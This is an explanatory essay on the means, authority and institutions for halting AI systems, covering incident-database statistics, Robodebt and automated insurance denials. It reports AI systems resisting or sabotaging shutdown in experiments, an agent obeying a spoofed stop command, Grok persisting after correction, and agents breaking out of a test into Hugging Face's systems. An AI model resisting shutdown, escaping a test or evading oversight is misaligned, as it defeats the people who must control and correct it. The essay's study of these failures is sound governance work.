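# Halting an AI system everywhere it runs: the means, the authority and the institutions

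## What it takes to stop an AI system everywhere

A system-wide halt stops an AI system everywhere it runs. People who object to an automated decision usually ask only for someone to review that decision. Suppose a lender's model marks down everyone from a certain town because of an error in its data. One applicant appeals, a loan officer reads the file, and the applicant gets the loan. The model hasn't changed, so it marks down the next applicant from that town, who may not appeal. An objection to one decision leaves the system running, whether it comes from the person affected or from an employee who refuses to carry out the decision.

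The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, thinks reversal is usually the right remedy, since someone contesting a loan or a grade wants a new decision and has no particular interest in switching off the model. Colorado will give consumers roughly that remedy from January 2027, when they can get a human review of an adverse outcome if such a review is commercially reasonable. Perez reserves the halt for models that make systematic errors. Such errors are very hard to see from a single case. In one of his scenarios, an ordinary assistant, deployed at scale with weak supervision, drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step would justify stopping it. Someone has to see the whole pattern, and that person may not have the power to act on it.

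A switch that could stop an AI system everywhere is popularly called a kill switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, none exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them.

### Where one model runs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The model by itself only produces output. If a user wants an email sent, the model produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. Perez emphasizes this division because the separate program is conventional software, and conventional measures work on it. Someone can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces.

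In an imaginary example, a developer (the firm that built the model) sells access to its model directly and through cloud companies. A hospital group uses the model in a purchasing agent that reorders supplies, writes to suppliers and pays invoices. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers and accounts. The hospital group is the deployer, and the firms that run the underlying computers are infrastructure operators. The table extends Perez's map of the points at which someone can halt an agent.

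| Where the model runs | Who can stop it there | What keeps running if only that place stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own or rented servers | The developer | Copies at cloud companies; customers' programs, with the instructions they have already received |
| Cloud companies that resell access | The cloud company, and the developer if its contract or its controls allow | The developer's own service and every other cloud |
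| A customer's product | The customer or its software supplier | The model, for everybody else who uses it |
| An agent's accounts and credentials | Whoever manages each account: here the hospital, its bank and its suppliers | The agent's program, and any account that nobody has blocked |
| Copied weights | Whoever runs the copy, or supplies its machines | Every other copy |

Even the case in the top row is complicated. The Indian Express (2026) reports that large models run in data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to preserve workloads during an outage. This setup makes it harder to stop a system by switching off a building. The developer can stop it more effectively by refusing requests where they arrive.

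The agent's accounts make it hard to halt completely. If the developer stops the model from answering, orders the agent has already issued may still go through. If the hospital blocks one login, the agent's program may retry, switch to another tool or send the task by a different route. If the hospital shuts down the server running the program, the program can start again on another server. A thorough halt requires revoking every credential, so somebody needs a list of them. A halt at any of these places does not undo finished work, such as emails sent or payments made.

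Telling the agent to stop is the weakest measure. Perez reviews more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over a user's messages, made most of the models more likely to resist. These situations were engineered, and models often suspect that they are being tested. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. The experiments therefore show that models can resist shutdown, but provide little evidence of how common this is.

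He also describes an agent with the opposite fault. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker can easily exploit an agent that obeys any plausible stop command. Both faults are reasons to use controls that sit outside the agent, where it cannot alter them, and that check who is giving the order.

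A developer may have no way to halt a model once others have copied its weights. Copying takes little time, and further training can make a descendant of the model hard to recognise, so an outsider can't easily confirm that anyone has deleted their copy. Weights can be stolen, but some developers also publish theirs deliberately, and once they do, they can't withdraw the model.

Cutting the electricity stops only the machines on that supply, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards. Perez concludes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it.

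### Steps short of a full shutdown

A halt can also be deliberately partial. The mildest version is to refuse new requests while letting work in progress finish. The hospital's agent would complete the order it was placing and accept no others.

The next option is to cut off some users and leave the rest alone. Axios describes a product for this called Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no outside test of this. Cutting off some users also requires telling them apart. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because a government order in effect required it to sort its users by nationality,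 which it could not do.

Reducing a system's computing power slows it down. This gives people time to work out what is happening, though any harm the system is doing continues at the lower speed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such throttling, as well as suspension or shutdown.

Disabling one capability is more selective. A developer can filter incoming questions and send those about dangerous biology, for example, to a weaker model. A deployer can take one tool away from an agent, so that the hospital's agent could still draft orders but no longer pay for them. Perez calls cutting back an agent's permissions like this a soft stop, and revoking its identity and authorisations altogether a hard stop.

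Finally, the operator can return to an earlier version. This works only if that version is still available and doesn't share the fault. The rollback also takes time to reach every copy in use, which matters a great deal in an emergency. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 has developers describe their plan for rolling a system back, their support for turning features off, and how long each takes to reach all endpoints.

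A narrower step disrupts the people who depend on the system less, but the person ordering it has to know more. To disable only the faulty capability, for example, they must know which one it is. Early in an incident that knowledge is often missing, so decision-makers tend towards broader measures. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined one such measure, a "full shutdown", which would have stopped the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies controlled by others.

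### Five questions about any halt

The same questions apply to halting an escalator, a refinery or an AI model. The first four below adapt Perez's framework, and the fifth comes from his discussion of how a stopped system returns to service.

1. Means: can anyone actually stop the system, at which place, how fast and with what side effects?
2. Authority: who may order a halt, and who may contest the order?
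3. Trigger: what evidence or event justifies the halt or sets it off?
4. Standing: whose knowledge or complaint counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?
5. Restart conditions: what must someone show, and to whom, before the system may run again?

Standing to recommend a shutdown is easily confused with authority to order one. California separated the two for its oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. Any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the employer must guarantee the right to do so, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

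Perez's simplest case is the red button on an escalator. The means is a button that stops the steps at once, and anyone present has the authority to press it. The trigger is a hazard in plain view that takes no expertise to recognise, so everyone has standing too. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reminds riders in *Escalator Safety* (2026) that the buttons are at both the top and the bottom, and tells them to press one and call 911 in an emergency.

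All of that was in place at Davis station in Somerville, outside Boston, when Steven McCluskey, aged 40, fell at the bottom of an escalator shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that the surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. It took 18 minutes for anyone to ring for help, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*. Riders passed the marked button for more than twenty minutes until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

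All the riders had the means and the permission to press the button, and some were willing to help, but none of them pressed it. Perhaps no one felt responsible for using an authority that everyone shared, or perhaps no one thought of the button. The second explanation may fit better with a study Perez also cites, in which street cameras in several countries showed at least one bystander intervening in nine out of ten public conflicts.

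The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In late July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and this time the person ahead hit the emergency stop, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but the publicity around the first death very likely had some effect.

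Advertising a stop button also carries a risk of misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalators' stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London tries to deter misuse by fining anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

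Perez wants every emergency halt order for an AI system to include its reasons, to expire after a short period unless someone shows a fresh need for it, and to specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. He found nothing in the forty AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed that settles who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

The other four questions have no short answers for an AI agent either. The means of halting it are partial and scattered across the places in the table above. Authority is split among firms, and a halt is triggered largely by the regulated firm's own judgement. The developer, deployer and user each know only part of the danger. Perhaps unsurprisingly, Perez found no halt of any kind in about four-fifths of the roughly 1,200 recorded AI incidents he examined.

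### When stopping does harm

An emergency stop can throw people off their feet, so escalators stop more gently when there is no emergency. Stopping badly is far more dangerous in a chemical plant. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps that material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the kind of accident the shutdown was supposed to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas.

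Engineers therefore plan the sequence in advance to reach a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depended on it cause no further harm. In the plants that Perez describes, protection comes in layers. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system closes valves in a set order when sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup. In a common design, if the control system loses power or signal, the process moves towards the safe state. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Similarly, under American law, a judge who halts a dangerous workplace may not shut out the workers needed to wind it down safely.

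The layers can fail too. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms reached the control room, but staff attributed them to a familiar condensate problem. The gas release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A powerful means of halting a system is also a target for attackers, as any central switch for turning off a widely used AI model would be.

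A system can be stopped and still be unsafe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a crew member parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town. The derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. Transport Canada's response dealt with how crews must secure a train after it has stopped.

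Stopping an AI system abruptly can leave its tasks half done. The hospital's purchasing agent might have cancelled a contract with one supplier but not yet placed the order with the next. A sensible sequence would be to block new payments, save a record of every open order somewhere the agent can't reach, stop the program and revoke its credentials, and then have staff work through the orders. Someone who cut power to the server first could lose the list of open orders. The Indian Express warns that abruptly shutting down AI systems could also disrupt power grids and financial services and might create openings for cyberattacks.

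Sequencing a shutdown helps only if there is something to fall back on. In one scenario in Perez, a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy allocation diverts power to its own computation, which takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Operators halt the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and people have no other supply in the meantime. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to keep a minimum service going during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. For the purchasing agent, the fallback could be as simple as a current list of suppliers and a few staff who still know how to order by telephone.

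## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

The finding that nothing halted the system in about four-fifths of recorded incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative compiles mostly from news reports. An entry can be any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Perez used a May 2026 copy containing 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003 and the median from 2024. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them, and two language models then coded the other 1,400.

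His definition of a stop covers anything that interrupted the deployment, from a cut-off firing inside one machine to a court order against a whole programme. The study therefore doesn't show how often anyone halts a system everywhere it runs, but it gives a rough upper limit, because a system-wide halt would also have counted as a stop.

### Coding the incidents

The two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, came from rival laboratories. Each coded every incident without seeing the other's answers, working from the database's summary and up to eight of the attached reports. They answered three main questions: whether an AI system was central to the harm or only incidental to it; what, if anything, stopped the system; and whether anything could have stopped it. The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.

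The feasibility question had four possible answers: someone used an available stop, a stop was available but nobody used it, no usable stop existed but one was possible in principle, or stopping the system was impossible even in principle. For the third answer, the coding also recorded which was missing, the technology or the legal authority.

Perez settled some of the models' disagreements himself and others with six written rules. He counted the remaining contested cases as stopped by default, which went against his own argument. He had fixed the questions before any of the 1,400 incidents were open to coding. He publicly registered the rules for disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and the registration shows that he didn't change them afterwards. But by the time he registered them, both models had finished coding and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents,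 which he acknowledges influenced the rules.

In 80% of the retained incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because most incidents have the same answer. Two coders who each picked "no stop" at random four times in five would agree roughly two-thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when coders do no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.46 here, well below the 0.77 of the last pilot, though kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates. The models agreed less often on whether a stop was feasible, giving the same answer in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32.

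The models could both be wrong even when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had picked hard, high-stakes cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. Some of the difficulty comes from the source material, and human coders would face it too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable.

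Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published a reply to it, but the current version dates only from 4 October 2026.

### Who stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. This result survives the obvious checks. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share with no stop was 82.6%, and resolving the contested cases the other way raises the overall share from 80% to about 86%. In the other 241 incidents, the stops came from these sources:

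| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In one of the private decisions, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its release, because it had begun posting racist and antisemitic messages. The agency orders include the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension of Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative grounds. One of these stopped facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The other 13 rested on private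 law. They include a 2020 Italian ruling that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders discriminated unlawfully, which required Deliveroo to change the system but not to switch it off.

Perez concludes that institutions usually stop harmful AI and that built-in switches rarely do. Reporting bias probably distorts this comparison more than any other result in the study. A built-in cut-off that works in time prevents the harm, so journalists may have nothing to report, whereas an official order to stop a system is itself news. The database's entries for Pony.ai and the São Paulo metro are titled after the suspensions, so those incidents may have been included because somebody stopped the system.

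Private withdrawals can also go unseen, since a company that quietly disables a faulty feature will look in the press like one that did nothing. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the same database and found 48 with a tagged public response, meaning an official acknowledgement from someone allegedly responsible for the system. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, but even among incidents added since then the share was only 5.8%. A firm can stop a system without acknowledging anything, so these figures don't measure how often systems were stopped, but they suggest that the models coding the incidents seldom had the company's own account of what it did.

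The boundary between a stop and a late withdrawal is also unclear. In 2016 a security robot ran over a small child in a shopping mall, causing a scrape and minor bruising, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because his rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete. Yet he counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, which came after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both decisions took machines out of service after someone had been harmed, so it is hard to see why only one counts. The number of stops therefore depends on how strictly the rule is drawn.

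### What was missing in the other 972 incidents

None of the incidents was coded as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972, there was a usable way to stop the system, but nobody used it. In the other 632, there was no usable way to stop it, though one was possible. The legal authority was missing in 506 of these and the technology in 126.

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions while journalists and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use at sentencing in 2016, with some cautions, and no other body had been set up to suspend it. His example of missing technology is the death of a Tesla driver in 2016. The car, running on Autopilot, failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and hazard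 detection good enough to stop the car in time did not yet exist.

The difference between an unused stop and missing authority is often slight. If a company could switch off its own system but no law obliges it to, one coder may record an unused stop, while another may record that no stop existed because nobody could require one. The models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Unless another rule applied, Perez counted these cases as unused stops, which works against his argument. Combining the two groups avoids the problem. The study treats the technical means as already present in 846 incidents, or 87% of those with no stop. These incidents lacked either the decision to use the means or the power to compel its use.

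A bigger weakness is how the coding rules treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms. The rules class these harms as legal gaps, on the ground that the law mainly lacks a duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. These harms make up a large part of the catalogue. The AI Incident Database's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 describes a prominent cluster of synthetic sexual imagery, including seven incidents centred on schools and involving minors.

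Both models cited the rule in explaining 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Perez tests only part of the rule's effect, by reversing the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement. If all 78 became technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 68%. If all 249 did, it would fall to 41% and the headline result would reverse. If the 249 were left out of the count, the legal share would be 67%.

There is a case for recoding at least some of them, since according to the study's own coding instrument, nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears. That sounds like a technical gap, but a legal duty can clearly help too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms in the United States to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removing an image, however, leaves the program that generated it running. An order to halt that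 program would also need a recipient, and Richards and colleagues found that the incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involve deepfakes. These cases are therefore weak evidence about system-wide halts, however they are coded.

### Agents, vehicles and robots

The pattern reverses for agentic systems and physical harms. Perez counts self-driving cars, patrolling robots and software agents as agentic, but not automatic emergency braking, which only reacts to a momentary condition.

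| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |
| Agentic system causing physical harm | 2 | 22 |

The reversal affects what lawmakers need to do. If most unstopped systems could be switched off by someone with the authority to require it, granting that authority would solve much of the problem. In the 30 agentic cases, it would achieve nothing unless someone also built a way to stop the system.

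Perez presents this breakdown as exploratory because it covers only 35 agentic cases and was not part of the registered plan. Vehicles, robots and software agents account for 29 of the 30 technical gaps. In the Tesla crash, the missing technology was a way to stop one car before it hit a truck, which is a different problem from taking every such car out of service. The 30 cases show a need for faster and better stops on the spot, but they don't show that system-wide halts of agents are technically infeasible.

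Missing technology was not the usual obstacle across all the agentic incidents either. Nothing stopped the system in 82 of the study's 120 agentic incidents. Subtracting the 35 cases above leaves 47 in which a usable stop existed but nobody used it, though some of these may be in this group only because of the rule for contested cases. On these figures, missing technology explains 30 of the 82 failures, and an unused stop explains more than half.

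Agentic systems were stopped most often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for ordinary tools. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Permits may also play a part, since an agency can suspend a permit for driverless tests. The kind of harm doesn't explain the pattern. At a given level of autonomy, systems that caused physical harm were about half as likely to be stopped as those that caused economic harm. These findings all depend on how the models classified each system's autonomy, and they disagreed more about that than about what had stopped the system. Perez settled the contested cases by hand and reports the result with caution.

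Only two of the 1,213 incidents in the record involve agents that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects and continued after its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case closely resembles an agent working around a shutdown to finish its task.

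This rarity may not last. Agentic systems make up about 10% of the catalogue, which goes back to 2003, long before companies deployed AI agents widely. The copy that Perez used also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The catalogue is growing quickly. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries between May and July 2026.

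The overall ratio of four legal gaps to every technical one is therefore a poor guide to the future, even if every case is coded correctly. Incidents involving deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring currently far outnumber those involving robots and agents. If agents come to account for more of the incidents, the share of technical gaps will probably rise, although better engineering could offset this. Perez has kept his scripts and workbooks so that he can rerun the breakdown on a later copy of the database, which will contain more relevant incidents.

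## Why individual objections fail: Robodebt and automated insurance denials

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The department that ran it could have switched it off at any time, so the case resembles the incidents in which Perez found a usable stop that nobody used. People who challenged their debts often won. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, counted about 29 tribunal decisions against the system's method by the end of May 2017. The government kept using that method to raise debts for another two and a half years.

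### Income averaging

Many Australian benefits depend on the recipient's earnings each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. The tax office holds a less detailed record, the total an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was too high for the benefit paid and the person didn't explain the difference, the software raised a debt. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. The overview from her final report appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

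A hypothetical student claims benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then works for the other half, earning $1,000 a fortnight (in Australian dollars, as throughout this case) and claiming nothing. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, so it credits her with $500 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported zero. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have received $200 too much each fortnight, or $2,600 in all. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, so she is billed $2,860 even though she owes nothing.

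Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual or short-term jobs. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), Terry Carney, a law professor who heard Robodebt cases on the tribunal, compares the method to dividing annual rainfall by 26, which cannot show how much rain fell in a particular fortnight.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Staff picked the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, checked them, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. According to Carney, 7% of mismatches ended in a debt. Robodebt removed most of the work staff had done on each file. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices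 a week, about as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

The checking now fell to the recipients. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others wouldn't help. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that a large share of the debts would fall on people who hadn't responded. People who did respond could also end up with a debt, because some confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76% of the people who had gone through the online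 system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

Carney argues that the government had no legal right to shift the burden of proof like this. Centrelink had to prove that a debt existed and how large it was, and an average isn't evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed one debt each

A recipient who disputed a debt first went through up to two internal reviews. She could then apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a government decision with its own. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal. The Canberra Times reported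 Holmes's finding that the decisions accepting it had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

The 431 rulings had little effect beyond the people who won them. First-tier hearings were private, only the applicant attended, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next person with the same kind of debt could not know that the tribunal had already rejected such debts. The rulings also did not bind other tribunal members, and the department relied on the fact that some of them still accepted averaging.

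The law required the secretary of the social services department to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. An official who had managed the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that its 400 staff could not possibly read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, though reading them was presumably not everyone's job. Reading only the decisions about averaging would also have been enough.

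The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. InDaily (2023) reported that Carney told the Royal Commission the department generally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but never appealed against a Robodebt ruling. In March 2017 he ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled against averaging, and the department's lawyers concluded that there were no grounds for a challenge.

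The reasoning became explicit in May 2018, in a recommendation quoted by Kyrou. It advised against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. So the department did what the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by obtaining better evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's.

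The department paused the online system once, in January 2017, to fix problems with the rollout after weeks of press coverage about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining the scheme. In April he concluded that it complied with the law, and the system resumed.

Officials had misled the Ombudsman. The social services department had a legal opinion from 2014 doubting that the law allowed averaging. It first gave him only a new in-house opinion supporting the method as a last resort. When he pressed for the older one, officials falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet its concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him and that this was serious corrupt conduct. The commission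 did not refer her for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. The scheme had therefore resumed on the assurance of an Ombudsman who lacked the facts, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

### The test cases and the repayments

A Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to ignore, but few cases got that far. Carney explains that applicants normally had to exhaust the tribunal process first, and those who won there no longer had a debt to challenge in court. People also have good reasons not to want to be a test case.

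When a woman named Masterton did bring a case in 2019, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department could have defended averaging in court and got a ruling, but it chose to recalculate the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. At its lawyers' suggestion, it also began to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers.

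Deanna Amato's case came next. Centrelink had sent letters about a debt of $2,754 to her old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. She learned of it when the government took her tax refund of $1,709. As the court date approached, Centrelink wiped this debt too, but her case went ahead, InnovationAus reported. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. The following Monday, about a week before the hearing, the government conceded in a letter to the court, The Canberra Times reported. On 27 November, with both sides' consent, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

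The court's order came eight days after the minister's announcement and concerned a single debt. No judge ever ordered the government to stop the scheme. The government probably stopped because its own lawyers had told it that it would lose in public.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money. According to Holmes, it repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Murphy gives slightly higher totals of at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. A class action, in which one lawsuit represents everyone affected, brought a further $112 million. The claimants' lawyers later appealed against that settlement, and the Federal Court approved an additional $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class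 action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the additional money. Payments are expected to begin before the end of the year, by which time some claimants will have waited a decade.

### Reviewers who sign what the software produces

Robodebt removed staff from the decision, and a natural remedy is to put a person back in. American health insurers say a person is involved in their decisions, but reporting and lawsuits about two insurers raise doubts about how much that person does.

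Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check whether a patient's diagnosis is on the company's list of accepted diagnoses for the treatment billed. If it isn't, the claim goes in a batch to a company doctor, who signs the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal records from early 2022 for their ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

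Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and points out that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. But a patient can still end up with the bill. The 1.2-second figure comes from leaked records, not a court finding. Patients brought a proposed class action in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

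The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company ended coverage according to the estimate even when the patients' doctors disagreed, that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving two based on the insurance contract. He excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process. He did not rule on whether the program was inaccurate or had decided anyone's coverage.

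The complaint shouldn't treat the 90% reversal rate as the program's error rate, since the patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The 0.2% appeal rate also looks low beside the figure for the whole market. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover every kind of treatment and mostly have nothing to do with nH Predict. Still, about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many would have survived an appeal.

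Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the medical news outlet STAT that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program projected. Employees with such a target can disagree with the program only occasionally, however good their reasons.

### Why a person in the loop often isn't a check

Governments rely on human reviewers too. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require that officials keep the discretion to override the software or that the human contribution be "meaningful". He found that all of them rest on the assumption that people can provide this oversight, and that the research mostly contradicts it. He also thinks such policies do harm by making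 faulty algorithms look safe to adopt.

The research he has in mind includes work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other information points against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms, with far more than 1.2 seconds for each, alongside a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

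The effect is not universal. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But because the experiments compared two sources of advice, people may still defer to both, and an official who defers to a wrong recommendation lets the error through whatever its source.

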